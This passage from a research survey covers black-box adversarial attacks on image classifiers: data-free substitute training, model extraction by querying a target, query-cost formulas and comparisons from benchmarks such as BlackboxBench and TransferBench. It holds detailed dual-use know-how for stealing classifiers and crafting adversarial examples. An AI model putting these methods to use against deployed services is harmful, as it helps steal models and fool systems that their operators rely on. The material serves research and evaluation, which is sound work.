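The substitutes and generators described so far learned from real images, often the same ones used to train the target model. In *data-free training*, an attacker without suitable images trains the substitute on generated images, using the target model's outputs as labels. The generator only supplies these training images, whereas in TREMBA and CG-Attack the attacker uses it to search for a perturbation. Once the substitute is trained, the attacker uses it to make the adversarial examples.

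The substitute training that Papernot and colleagues introduced in 2016 takes its labels from the target model but needs real images to start from. The attacker queries the target model with these seed images and trains a substitute on the labels it returns, then changes each image along the substitute's gradient and queries the target model again to label the changed images. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, explain that this *adversarial augmentation* corrects the substitute near its decision boundary. But the changed images stay close to the seeds, and seeds can be hard to get. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Delving into Data*, give the example of photographs of people, which are protected by privacy laws in many countries.

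### Copying labels and copying gradients

A thief who wants to sell a cheaper copy of a service needs a substitute that gives the right labels. The usual measure is *accuracy*, the share of real test images that the substitute classifies correctly. *Fidelity* is the share on which it gives the same label as the target model, even when that label is wrong. Oliynyk and colleagues found that substitutes reproduce a target's correct labels much better than its errors, so a more accurate target is easier to copy with high fidelity.

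An attacker who wants adversarial examples needs a substitute whose scores change in the same direction as the target's when the image changes. High accuracy does not guarantee this. Suppose a target model separates cats from dogs by the margin 2a − b, where a and b are two values in the image, and b equals −a in every real image. A substitute that computes −3b then gives the same margin as the target, 3a, on every real image. But its gradient is (0, −3), which is 63 degrees away from the target's gradient of (2, −1).

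A substitute can also have low accuracy and a good gradient. One with the margin 2a − b + 100 classifies every ordinary image as a cat, so it is right on only half of a balanced test set, but its gradient is identical to the target's.

The example also shows why invented images can be useful. An image with a = 1 and b = 1 is unlike any in the real data. The target gives it a margin of 1 and the −3b substitute gives it −3, so one query reveals an error that no real image would have revealed.

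### DaST: a generator with one branch per class

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020) describe in *DaST* what they believe is the first method to train a substitute for adversarial attacks without any real data. The method uses three networks: the target model T, the substitute S and a generator G. The generator has a separate branch of layers for each class, followed by layers shared by all branches. Otherwise, a generator trained without real images tends to produce only a few classes, and the substitute learns nothing about the others.

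Training repeats the following steps:

1. The attacker draws a random vector z and a class n. Branch n and the shared layers turn z into an image x = G(z, n).
2. The attacker sends x to the target model and receives T(x).
3. The substitute takes a training step that brings S(x) closer to T(x).
4. The generator takes a training step towards images on which S and T disagree and which S assigns to class n.

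The substitute's loss is the disagreement itself:

L_S = d( T(x), S(x) )

If the target returns probabilities, d is the Euclidean distance between the two lists of probabilities. If it returns only a label, d is the substitute's cross-entropy for that label. The generator's loss is

L_G = exp( −d( T(x), S(x) ) ) + 0.2 · CE( S(x), n )

where CE is the cross-entropy. For example, if the target gives an image the probabilities 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and the substitute gives it 0.6 and 0.4, then d is 0.42 and the first term is 0.65. If the two models agreed, d would be 0 and the first term would be 1. The generator lowers its loss, so this term favours images on which the models disagree. The second term keeps the branches apart, because branch n has to produce images of class n.

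Ideally, the second term would use the target's output, as CE(T(x), n), but training the generator on it would require the target's gradient. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the substitute's output instead and argue that the two models become more alike as training proceeds.

The first term has the same difficulty. It depends on the image through both T(x) and S(x), but only S can pass a gradient back to the generator, so the calculation treats T(x) as a constant. The resulting gradient can be wrong. Suppose the target gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, the substitute gives it 0.6, and a small change to the image raises both by 0.05. The real gap stays at 0.3, but the calculation holds the target at 0.9 and gets a gap of 0.25. This trains the generator to avoid the change even though it leaves the real gap the same.

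### What DaST achieved with scores and with labels

Zhou and colleagues used the trained substitutes to make adversarial examples with BIM, a white-box attack that takes repeated signed gradient steps, much like PGD. For comparison, they also used a network trained on the same real images as the target.

| Target model | Substitute learned from | Accuracy of substitute | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
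|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | scores | 97.82% | 96.36% | 57.22% |
| MNIST network | labels | 83.95% | 64.61% | 29.18% |
| MNIST network | real training set | | 85.70% | 37.83% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | scores | 25.15% | 59.71% | 20.22% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | labels | 20.35% | 28.42% | 15.26% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | real training set | | 59.18% | 17.43% |
| Azure example model | scores | 79.35% | 96.42% | 50.21% |
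| Azure example model | labels | 90.75% | 98.35% | 71.15% |
| Azure example model | real training set | | 66.25% | 19.31% |

The CIFAR-10 substitute trained on scores labels only a quarter of the test images correctly, compared with a tenth for random guessing. It is too inaccurate to be useful as a stolen copy of the target, but its gradients were evidently good enough for an attack. Its adversarial examples fooled the target about as often as those from a network trained on the real data, though their perturbations were slightly larger, with an average L2 size of 1.18 compared with 1.00 to 1.01.

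The result depends heavily on the substitute's architecture. The table uses a ResNet-50 substitute for CIFAR-10. Untargeted success rose to 93.13% with a VGG-13, which is closely related to the target, and fell to 31.70% with a ResNet-18. An attacker who knows nothing about the target cannot tell which to choose.

For the live test, Zhou and colleagues deployed the handwritten-digit model from a Microsoft Azure tutorial as a web service and treated its workings as unknown. The test therefore used a real remote interface, but not a commercial product, and the model was simple, with an accuracy of 91.93%. Training leveled off after 20 million queries with labels and 2 million with scores.

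Labels gave better results than scores on Azure, which is unusual. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers and found that those comparing labels with probability scores favoured the scores. Zhou and colleagues attribute the Azure result to overfitting, saying that the scores of such a simple model gave the substitute too much detail to learn.

The attacker makes all of these queries while training the substitute. The finished substitute can then be used to create adversarial examples without querying the target again, so the average number of queries per example falls as the attacker alters more images.

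### Estimating the gradient through the target

An attacker who receives scores can estimate the target's missing gradient instead of using DaST's shortcut. MAZE (Kariyappa and colleagues, 2021) and DFME (Truong, Maini and colleagues, 2021) do this. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) describes both as training the generator to maximise the disagreement between target and substitute, using zeroth-order estimates of the target's gradient.

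The generator's parameters determine the pixels, which in turn determine the disagreement. Because the generator is a local network, the attacker can calculate how the pixels depend on the parameters and needs to estimate only how the disagreement depends on the pixels. The attacker makes these estimates using forward differences along random directions, as in ZO-signSGD, and then backpropagates them through the generator to its parameters.

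Each direction takes one more query. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so by the q/d argument an estimate from a single direction has a typical cosine of only 0.018 with the true gradient. The generator needs a very large number of these estimates before the noise cancels. DaST's gradient needs no extra queries but leaves out the target's share. The estimated gradient includes that share, but it is noisy and takes many queries. Estimating it also requires the target's probabilities, because the small differences being measured almost never change a label.

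When Nguyen and colleagues ran DFME on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, the substitute reached 59.09% accuracy after 30 million queries, compared with the target's 95.55%. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the substitute reached 24.26% after the same number of queries.

Those figures measure accuracy, and DFME looks much better as a source of gradients. Zhang, Li and colleagues ran it for 4 million queries on another CIFAR-10 ResNet-34 in *Towards Efficient Data Free Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2022). (They give the number as 400 million in one place, but their plot of the run ends at 4 million.) The substitute's accuracy was only 43.9%, yet untargeted BIM examples made on it fooled the target 97.8% of the time. A substitute trained by their own method was 18 points more accurate, at 61.9%, but its success rate was almost the same, at 98.0%.

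### Why the training fails

The generator is trained to increase the disagreement between the substitute and the target model, while the substitute is trained to reduce it. Zhang and colleagues plotted the losses during training and found that this process can fail in two ways.

One problem is *convergence failure*, in which the generator and substitute keep undoing each other's progress. With DaST, both losses swung sharply. The substitute's accuracy stayed at about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes, and the attack's success rate declined. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the generator's inaccurate information about where the substitute and target disagree.

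The other is *mode collapse*, in which the generator turns different random vectors into almost the same images. If the target labels all of these images "frog", the substitute soon learns to predict "frog" every time, its loss falls to nearly zero, and further queries don't improve it. In the DFME run, the substitute's loss stayed close to zero while the generator's loss rose, and both accuracy and attack success plateaued at a low level.

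The training loss may be low only because the generator has stopped producing difficult images, so a low loss is not evidence of a good substitute.

### Making the images more varied

Wang and colleagues tackle the lack of variety with three changes to the generator. They replace DaST's separate branches with a learned vector for each class, from which two small layers compute a scale and a shift. Every block of the generator multiplies its output by the scale and adds the shift, so one network can produce all the classes. DaST's generator needs a branch for each class, so it would need 1,000 branches for ImageNet.

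They also add a network that tries to recover the random vector and the class from the image. If two vectors produced the same image, this network could not determine which one was used, so the generator has to produce visibly different images from different vectors. The last change penalises the generator when the substitute gives similar outputs for images of different classes.

Varied synthetic images do not necessarily lie near the target's decision boundary, so Wang and colleagues run a white-box attack on them at every step and also train the substitute on the target's outputs for the resulting adversarial examples. This applies Papernot's augmentation to synthetic seed images instead of real ones.

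In a test on a CIFAR-100 target that returned scores, adding the method's parts one at a time raised the untargeted success rate from 8.27% to 21.38% with the new class control, 26.31% with the recovery network, 31.27% with the penalty for similar classes and 35.48% with the adversarial examples. Most of the gain came from getting the generator to cover the classes properly.

Wang and colleagues also report that substitutes trained on the target's own training images gave weaker attacks than substitutes trained on synthetic images. Against a CIFAR-10 VGG-16, the success rate was 23.15% with the real images and 42.31% with the synthetic ones. They suggest that real images may produce a more accurate substitute but are too few and too alike to show where the target's decision boundary lies. This fits the earlier example, in which only an unreal image showed that the substitute's gradient was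 wrong.

The comparison may overstate the point, because the real-data baseline looks weak. Suya and colleagues used local models to reach the target class on 63.6% of CIFAR-10 images, which is a harder task, although they attacked several models together and used different settings. Yan and colleagues found that their Subspace Attack needed far fewer queries when its substitutes were trained on the target model's training set.

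### Should the images lie near a boundary?

Sun, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring Effective Data for Surrogate Training Towards Black-box Attack*, also from 2022, argue that Wang and colleagues' penalty points the wrong way. Images that clearly belong to one class are easy to copy and say little about how the target decides between classes. Sun and colleagues want every image to belong to its class only narrowly, so they add this loss to the generator:

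L_sim = | average of ( highest other logit − logit of the image's own class ) |

If the substitute gave the cat photograph logits of 2.0 for "cat", 1.6 for "dog" and 0 for "fox", the photograph would contribute 0.4, the difference between the two highest logits. If the logit for "cat" were 6.0, it would contribute 4.4. The ordinary class loss keeps the image on the right side of the boundary.

Another loss spreads the generated images across the decision boundaries, because images near only one boundary would leave the others unexplored. In a batch of generated cats, for example, the probability not assigned to "cat" should fall on "dog" as often as on "fox", so that some images lie near each neighbouring class.

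Both methods train on images near the boundary, so they differ less than this argument suggests. Wang and colleagues create these images by attacking the substitute, while Sun and colleagues have the generator produce them directly.

Sun and colleagues also give up strict data-free training. They use *proxy* photographs, 4,000 by default, from two other collections, one of scenes and one of birds. The generator competes with a *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell generated images from these real ones. This restricts the generator to images that look somewhat natural, which leaves a much smaller space to search.

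The following untargeted success rates are for a VGG-13 substitute against a CIFAR-10 VGG-16:

| Training images for the substitute | Target returns scores | Target returns labels |
|---|---|---|
| target's own training set | 23.15% | 10.43% |
| DaST | 32.45% | 19.34% |
| Wang and colleagues | 42.31% | 26.92% |
| Sun and colleagues, with scenes as proxies | 77.54% | 75.00% |

The last method clearly does best, and it does almost as well without access to the scores. But the figures for DaST and for Wang and colleagues' method are the same as in Wang and colleagues' own tables, so they don't come from a new test under shared conditions. Zhou and colleagues had reported 56.14% for DaST with the same white-box attack and two architectures, and with access to scores.

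Sun and colleagues also tested the parts separately. With the class loss alone, 18.60% of the attacks succeeded. Adding the discriminator raised this to 28.59%, and adding either of the two new losses as well raised it to about 50%. Because every version with the new losses also had the discriminator, the experiment doesn't show how well they would work without any real photographs. The content of the photographs seems to matter little, since 75.51% of the attacks still succeeded when the photographs showed birds instead of scenes.

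### Ending the contest between generator and substitute

Zhang and colleagues changed the game itself. Their generator no longer looks for disagreement. It tries to produce images that resemble the target's training data, and its loss contains no answers from the target at all:

L_G = CE( S(x), y ) − α · H

Here y is a randomly chosen class and H is the entropy of the substitute's average prediction over a batch. Entropy is zero if every image belongs to the same class and highest if the images are spread evenly over all classes, so maximising it discourages mode collapse. The attacker also softens the labels at random, for example by asking for 90% "cat" instead of 100%, to vary the images within each class.

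The generator starts from new random parameters in every epoch, or round of training. It therefore cannot stay collapsed, and its images go into a growing store from which the substitute learns separately. The substitute gives extra weight to two kinds of image:

- images that the target and the substitute label differently, which lie between the two models' boundaries;
- images whose adversarial versions get the same label from both models, which suggests that the boundaries run close together there. Checking this takes an additional query.

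The table gives BIM success rates on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-34 after 250,000 queries, as measured by Zhang and colleagues.

| Method | Untargeted, scores | Untargeted, labels | Targeted, scores | Targeted, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaST | 34.75% | 34.43% | 8.40% | 7.81% |
| DFME | 43.33% | 42.07% | 18.70% | 18.32% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 99.32% | 99.22% | 73.93% | 76.95% |

Removing the entropy term lowered untargeted success from 99.26% to 93.78%, and removing either of the extra weights lowered it by between two and three points. Each drop is much smaller than the lead of more than 50 points over DFME, so most of that lead must come from what the reduced versions still have in common, above all the separation of the two training stages.

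On the Azure tutorial model, the method reached a 100% success rate after 9,200 queries, whereas DaST used millions. The substitute's accuracy was 89.11%. However, digits are an easy case, and the perturbation budget was 32/255 per pixel, four times the CIFAR-10 budget.

### MetaDFME: knowing when to stop

An attacker without real data also has no test images, so they have to decide when to stop training without knowing how good the substitute is. Experiments tend to hide this problem because researchers can measure the substitute's accuracy on real test images and report the highest value it reached.

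Every update to the generator changes the kind of images it produces, so the substitute may forget what it learned from earlier images as it trains on new ones. Nguyen and colleagues show how much this can affect accuracy with DisGUIDE, a method by Rosenthal and colleagues (2023). On CIFAR-10, its substitute had an accuracy of 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million.

DisGUIDE trains two substitutes, along with a generator that produces images on which they disagree. If one substitute classifies an image as a cat and the other as a dog, at least one must differ from the target. The attacker can compute this disagreement and its gradient locally, without querying the target or estimating gradients. It needs the target's outputs only to train the substitutes, and labels are enough for that.

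MetaDFME, the method that Nguyen and colleagues propose, keeps this arrangement and adds meta-learning to steady the generator. In each round:

1. A copy of the generator starts from the shared parameters θ and takes two training steps towards images that divide the substitutes and cover all the classes. This gives the adapted parameters θ′.
2. The shared parameters move part of the way towards the adapted ones: θ(next) = θ + ε · ( θ′ − θ ).
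3. The adapted copy produces a batch of images, and the target labels them.
4. Both substitutes train on the new batch and on older images from a store of up to a million.

Step 2 uses the same kind of update as MCG, except that each task is a round of the attack. The shared parameters should capture what useful images from different rounds have in common, and the two quick steps adapt them to the current substitutes.

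| Method | Answers | Queries | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | scores | 30 million | 59.09% | 24.26% |
| DisGUIDE | labels | 10 million | 81.82% | 50.21% |
| MetaDFME | labels | 10 million | 85.24% | 56.42% |
| target model itself | | | 95.55% | 77.28% |

MetaDFME's advantage is larger for an attacker who stops early. During the second quarter of the CIFAR-10 attack, its substitute had a mean accuracy of 76.37%, compared with 61.20% for DisGUIDE. In the last quarter, the figures were 82.95% and 80.94%.

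The number of adaptation steps affects accuracy about as much as the choice between MetaDFME and DisGUIDE. MetaDFME reached 81.00% with one step, 85.24% with two and 83.22% with five. With a single adaptation step, the update to the shared parameters is just a shortened ordinary gradient step, and accuracy was no better than DisGUIDE's.

Nguyen and colleagues were measuring model theft, so they report the substitute's accuracy and not the success of adversarial examples. Their results don't show whether the steadier substitute also has better gradients. The DFME substitute whose adversarial examples fooled the target 97.8% of the time was only 43.9% accurate, so an attacker who only wants adversarial examples might need far fewer than 10 million queries.

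### Taking the training images from a diffusion model

Attackers can use a public image generator instead of training their own. In *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompted Stable Diffusion with "a photo of a" followed by each class name. They generated 200,000 images per dataset and shrank them to the target's input size. They first trained the substitute on these images with the class names as labels, which required no queries. They then trained it on the target's outputs for a selection of the images.

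On CIFAR-10, the substitute was 80.6% accurate before the first query. With 5,000 queries that returned only labels, accuracy rose to 81.5%, so nearly all of the accuracy came from the diffusion model. When Shi and colleagues skipped the preliminary training and used only the 5,000 labelled images, accuracy was 47.9%. On some small subsets of ImageNet, they allowed only 30 to 130 queries, far too few to teach a network ten classes from scratch.

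More queries helped the attack much more than they helped accuracy:

| Queries | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Untargeted attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 84.22% | 68.79% |
| 200,000 | 87.8% | 99.32% |

Accuracy rose by less than 4 percentage points and attack success by more than 30. Shi and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy goes with higher attack success, but they found a different pattern when they tested the substitute at intervals during the preliminary training. Its accuracy kept rising, while the success of its adversarial examples peaked within the first five epochs and then gradually declined. They advise an attacker who wants adversarial examples to stop training early. A network that continues to train on the same images apparently gets better at classifying them while its gradients become less like the target's.

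It is unclear whether the two rows describe attacks that used scores or only labels. In a separate test with 150,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 98.68% of images when it used scores and 70.79% when it used only labels, so the 99.32% looks like a result with scores. But the accuracies in the rows fit the label-only tests, since with scores the substitute had reached 88.8% after just 5,000 queries. If both columns describe the label-only setting, most of the gain in attack success must have come between 150,000 and 200,000 queries.

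In the score-based setting, all six success rates that Shi and colleagues report for their method on CIFAR-100 are exactly 1.00 percentage point higher than the corresponding rates on CIFAR-10. Separate measurements on two datasets are very unlikely to differ by the same amount every time, so the CIFAR-100 results also need an independent check.

Their results for earlier methods also conflict with the earlier reports. They give Zhang and colleagues' method a success rate of 55.43% on CIFAR-10 with labels and 150,000 queries, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reported 98.0% with 60,000 queries and the same perturbation budget. DFME also does worse in the new test, with 19.54% instead of the 42.07% that Zhang and colleagues measured at 250,000 queries. These methods depend on many training settings, and a competitor's version often performs worse than the original. The differences between papers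 are at least as large as many of the claimed improvements.

Oliynyk and colleagues used diffusion-generated images to copy CIFAR-10 classifiers, relying only on the labels those classifiers returned. They needed at most 45,000 queries, fewer than the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set. They report results comparable to those of earlier data-free attacks with about a hundredth of the queries. This supports the view that the earlier attacks used most of their millions of queries to teach a generator what images look like.

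"Data-free" has a weaker meaning here than in DaST. The attacker collects no photographs, but the diffusion model was trained on an enormous number of them, including many of cats, ships and trucks. The attacker must also know the class names to write prompts. If the target model sorts a manufacturer's parts by internal codes, those codes would not be useful prompts, and a public image generator might not have been trained on images of such parts.

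### Can the substitute produce the attack itself?

A trained substitute only classifies images, so the attacker still has to run BIM or PGD on it for each new image. Zhou and colleagues named this as a limitation of DaST and planned a training method that would generate attacks directly.

A *generative substitute* would take an image and return a perturbation in a single pass, without search or gradient steps. Training it would still require a local copy of the target, because the attacker must backpropagate the loss through a model whose gradients are available. The attacker could query the target with the resulting adversarial examples and use its outputs to correct the copy, which would concentrate the queries on the images that matter for the attack. The copy's accuracy on ordinary images would matter only to the extent that it improved the copy's gradients.

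MCG's first perturbation fooled one ImageNet network on 60% of images and another on 71%, but its generator had trained on real photographs of the same ten classes. A generator trained without real data would have to learn from synthetic images and then perturb photographs. Its perturbations would fail wherever the synthetic images and photographs differ in ways that affect the target's gradient.

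## Do substitutes and generators save queries once every cost is counted?

A substitute that fools the target model with one query per image may have taken millions of queries to train. A full count therefore includes the training queries, the queries for each attacked image, and whatever the attacker already had, such as labelled photographs, pretrained networks and computing time. Training and attack queries can be added together, but photographs can't be converted into an equivalent number of queries.

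### When training pays for itself

Let F be the number of training queries, Q the mean number of queries per image without the substitute, and q the mean number with it. For n images, an attacker needs nQ queries without the substitute and F + nq with it. The totals are equal when

n = F / (Q − q)

With F = 200,000, Q = 400 and q = 1, this gives 501.3. After 501 images, the attacker with the substitute has used 200,501 queries and the attacker without it 200,400. After 502 images, the totals are 200,502 and 200,800, so the substitute saves queries overall from the 502nd image onward.

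The table applies the formula to the number of queries some data-free methods use in training. It assumes that every adversarial example made on the substitute succeeds on its first query. For direct attacks, it uses 75 queries, which is close to Square Attack's mean for untargeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, and 7,500 queries, which is close to the mean of Moon and colleagues' block search for targeted attacks on Inception v3.

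| Training queries | Pays off from image number, if a direct attack takes 75 queries | 400 queries | 7,500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,200 (Zhang and colleagues, digits) | 125 | 24 | 2 |
| 250,000 (Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR-10) | 3,379 | 627 | 34 |
| 2 million (DaST, digits) | 27,028 | 5,013 | 267 |
| 4 million (DFME, CIFAR-10) | 54,055 | 10,026 | 534 |

These numbers are only a rough guide because the query counts for training are for small images, while two of the counts for direct attacks are for ImageNet, where a data-free substitute would probably need more training. They still show that training a substitute makes most sense for targeted attacks or very large numbers of images.

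The result also depends on which direct attack the attacker would otherwise use. On Inception v3, NES averaged 1,660 queries and Square Attack averaged 197. A substitute that took 200,000 queries to train would start saving queries at the 121st image compared with NES, but only at the 1,021st compared with Square Attack.

If an attack needs more queries per image with a substitute than without one, training the substitute never saves queries. With substitutes trained on 2,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, Yan and colleagues' Subspace Attack averaged 392 queries per image, compared with 713 for Bandits. If the attacker had to get those labels from the target, the total saving would exceed the 2,000 training queries from the seventh image. But in Feng and colleagues' test, SignHunter averaged 135 to 244 queries on four other CIFAR-10 networks, with almost the same perturbation budget. If it did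 as well on Yan and colleagues' network, the substitutes would save no queries compared with SignHunter.

The attacker must also make the training queries before producing the first adversarial example. At a limit of 1,000 queries a day, this would take 200 days, and if the operator replaced the model in that time, the attacker might have to start again.

Most attacks with substitutes or generators, including P-RGF, BASES, TREMBA and CG-Attack, use networks trained without querying the target, so F is zero and any saving in queries starts with the first image.

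### What failed attacks add

The cost of one adversarial example, failures included, can be worked out from the figures that papers usually report. If A is the mean over successful attacks, s the success rate and M the query limit, it is

A + M(1 − s)/s

If an attack is limited to 10,000 queries per image and succeeds on 97.3% of images, counting the queries used in failed attempts adds 277 to the mean per adversarial example. This can reverse a ranking. In Feng and colleagues' untargeted ImageNet tests, CG-Attack had lower mean query counts than SignHunter, the lowest being 77. But on the network where CG-Attack succeeded on 97.3% of images, it would have needed at least 354 queries per adversarial example under that limit. SignHunter never failed and averaged at most 316 queries, so it would have needed fewer.

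Failures also change the break-even point. Suppose the substitute from the first example fools the target on only 60% of images, while the direct attack always succeeds with a mean of 400 queries. What follows depends on whether the attacker can skip an image:

- If any images will do, each adversarial example made on the substitute costs 1/0.6, or 1.7, queries. Training pays off from the 503rd adversarial example, which takes about 838 images.
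- If every image has to succeed, the attacker uses the direct attack on the remaining 40%. At 400 queries each, the mean cost with the substitute is 1 + 0.4 × 400 = 161 queries, and training pays off from the 837th image.
- If the remaining images are also harder for the direct attack, the saving shrinks further. Suppose they take 700 queries each and the others 200, which keeps the overall mean at 400. The mean cost with the substitute is then 281 queries, and training pays off only from the 1,681st image.

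The last case is probably the most realistic. In Suya and colleagues' test on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, NES needed about 50% more queries on the images whose local candidates had failed to transfer than on all images. A substitute therefore tends to save queries on images that would have needed fewer anyway.

### BlackboxBench: attacks with and without substitutes

*Towards Evaluating Transfer-Based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) criticised earlier evaluations for making unfair comparisons and considering too few substitute and target models. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), Wang, Ge and colleagues argue that there is still no standard framework for evaluating transfer attacks.

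For BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues implemented 16 score-based attacks in shared code and ran 988 evaluations, each testing one attack on one target model in one setting. They attacked six CIFAR-10 networks and eight ImageNet networks, five of which had been trained to resist adversarial examples. The four settings combined untargeted or targeted attacks with an L-infinity or L2 perturbation budget. The main comparison, on an ImageNet ResNet-50, used budgets of 0.03 for L-infinity and 3 for L2, with limits of 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones. Each targeted attack aimed for the class in the middle of the target model's ranking.

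MCG, which uses a generator to find a starting point for an ordinary query attack, came first in both untargeted and targeted attacks. P-RGF, which adds a substitute's gradient to random directions, was close behind. Among the attacks without a substitute, Square Attack was the best random search and SignHunter the best of those that Zheng and colleagues class as gradient estimation. MCG, P-RGF, BASES and CG-Attack reached high success rates with the fewest queries. After 10,000 queries, almost every untargeted attack had a high success rate, so the substitutes mainly reduced the number of queries needed.

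The ranking does not seem to depend on which images were used. Zheng and colleagues drew five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, each with one image per class, and found that success rates and query counts varied little between sets.

The advantage was less clear when the perturbation budget was very small. With an L-infinity budget of 1/255, MCG and Square Attack both had success rates of 31%, the highest of any attack. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless write that the four leading attacks with substitutes did better than the others at every budget.

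BlackboxBench counts only the queries made during successful attacks and leaves out the resources needed to obtain the extra networks. Its results therefore show how much a substitute helps an attacker who already has one. It measures how hard a model is to attack by dividing the mean number of queries by the success rate, which also undercounts the queries used in failed attacks. For an attack with a mean of 500 queries, a success rate of 80% and a limit of 10,000, this ratio is 625, but the attacker makes an average of 3,000 queries per adversarial example if failed attacks run to the limit.

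BlackboxBench's tests of transfer attacks suggest that much of the saving comes from examples that are built entirely on substitutes and still fool the target. The best combination used five substitutes and SIA, a method that transforms different parts of the image in different ways before computing the substitutes' gradients. In untargeted attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.03, it fooled 17 ImageNet networks on 78.5% of images on average. Those 17 included the five substitutes, but even if the attack always fooled them, it must have fooled the other twelve on at least about 70% of images on average. An attacker with these substitutes would need only one query for each of those images, to submit the finished example.

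### TransferBench: the same substitutes with and without refinement

Attacks such as BASES could improve on transfer alone because they use the target's scores to adjust the weight of each substitute. *TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) tests whether this adjustment helps.

Brau and colleagues compared eight published attacks with simple baselines. The attacks used from three substitutes (the Subspace Attack and Suya and colleagues' hybrid attack) to 20 (BASES). Some baselines never query the target. Another, the naive average, weights all substitutes equally. It can query the target to check whether an image has succeeded, but it never changes the weights in response.

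The comparison covers CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 11 target models, eight of them for ImageNet. Each dataset has three scenarios:

- In the homogeneous scenario, the substitutes have similar architectures to the target model.
- In the heterogeneous scenario, the substitutes come from different families of architectures.
- In the robust homogeneous scenario, the target model has been trained to resist attacks.

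With different choices of target and substitutes, this makes 17 settings according to the abstract and 16 according to the project's website.

The published attacks did worse than the baselines in every scenario. Brau and colleagues report in their poster that refining the weights never improved on the naive average, though in the abstract they write only that refinement brings "little to no benefit". The choice of substitutes mattered much more. Similar architectures gave high success rates, and mixing in different families reduced them sharply.

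An attack's success rate can rise with more queries even if the attack learns nothing from the scores. Suppose each new image has a 30% chance of fooling the target, regardless of earlier scores. After five attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Real attempts on the same photograph are not independent, so the rate would rise more slowly. Still, to show that an attack learns from the scores, it has to beat a baseline that makes the same number of attempts without using the scores.

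This makes the BASES results harder to interpret. On VGG-19, success rises from 54% at the first query to 95.9% within 50 queries, but this gain combines the effects of better weights and of trying many different images.

### Why both benchmarks can be right

BlackboxBench compares attackers with and without substitutes. TransferBench gives every attacker substitutes and compares those who learn from the scores with those who don't. A substitute can therefore save many queries even if adjusting its weight saves none.

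For example, suppose a direct attack takes 400 queries per image, while an attack that weights a set of substitutes equally succeeds on 70% of images at the first query. Suppose also that adjusting the weights over 50 queries succeeds on no more images than 50 attempts with equal weights. BlackboxBench would record a large saving, and TransferBench would find no benefit from adjusting the weights.

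The two benchmarks also cover different attacks, and TransferBench's eight do not include MCG or P-RGF, the leaders in BlackboxBench. MCG continues with a search over pixels, where the scores clearly matter. NES relies entirely on scores and succeeds even in targeted attacks when it has thousands of queries. TransferBench's result concerns attacks meant to succeed within a few queries, fewer than the 50 needed for a single NES step.

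### Hardened targets

Both results depend on substitutes that resemble the target. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani and colleagues tested the case where the target has been trained on adversarial examples and the substitutes have not. They ran untargeted attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, about half of BlackboxBench's. The table gives the success rates of two attacks with ordinary substitutes and of Square Attack, which uses no substitutes.

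| Attack | Substitutes | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASES | 10 | 81.08% | 2.83% | 1.26% |
| TREMBA | 4 | 89.56% | 3.56% | 1.25% |
| Square Attack | none | 79.04% | 16.05% | 8.65% |

(Djilani and colleagues also give 79% as Square Attack's success rate with a budget of 16/255 and twice as many queries, so its figure for the ordinary network is uncertain.)

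The substitutes gave an advantage on the ordinary ResNet-50, but on the hardened ResNet-50, which has the same architecture, Square Attack succeeded more than four times as often as TREMBA and almost six times as often as BASES. White-box attacks still succeeded on 43.84% of images, so many of the failures occurred even though adversarial examples existed.

In a further test, apparently with a larger perturbation budget, doubling the number of queries raised BASES's success rate on the hardened ResNet-50 only from 13.76% to 14.05%. TREMBA, which searches a generator's latent space rather than a set of weights, improved from 32.67% to 37.79%. The small gain for BASES is consistent with TransferBench's finding that adjusting the weights adds little.

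Adversarially trained substitutes raised BASES's success rate on Swin-L to 12.55%, above Square Attack's 8.65%. But one of them was Swin-B, a smaller network from the same family that the same researchers had trained in the same way. An attacker would rarely have a substitute so similar to an unknown target. The adversarially trained substitutes also lowered success rates on the ordinary ResNet-50, from 81.08% to 17.94% for BASES and from 89.56% to 67.54% for TREMBA.

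A defended target can be vulnerable because part of it resembles the attacker's substitutes. One model that Djilani and colleagues tested combined a hardened network with an ordinary one. It ranked second against white-box attacks on the leaderboard they used, but several attacks with ordinary substitutes fooled it more often than they fooled networks ranked much lower. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the ordinary network made it vulnerable.

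These results look much worse for substitutes than BlackboxBench's tests on defended models. In those tests, MCG's success rate was only 10% to 15% lower than on an undefended ResNet-50, and it still used the fewest queries. However, the tests allowed 100,000 queries and a perturbation budget of 0.03, or 7.65/255, and one of the two adversarially trained targets had been trained only against changes of up to 1/255. Djilani and colleagues did not test MCG, so it isn't known how well it would do under their stricter conditions.

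### How much of the saving comes from similarity?

The table compares the savings from close and distant substitutes in earlier experiments, measured as the reduction in mean queries relative to an attack without substitutes. All the attacks were untargeted, and the CG-Attack row combines results for four CIFAR-10 networks.

| Attack | Compared with | Closest match | More distant matches |
|---|---|---|---|
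| CG-Attack | SignHunter | 72% (same training data) | 19% (different classes) |
| Subspace Attack with dropout | Bandits | 84% (target's training set) | 70% (10,000 other images), 45% (2,000 other images) |
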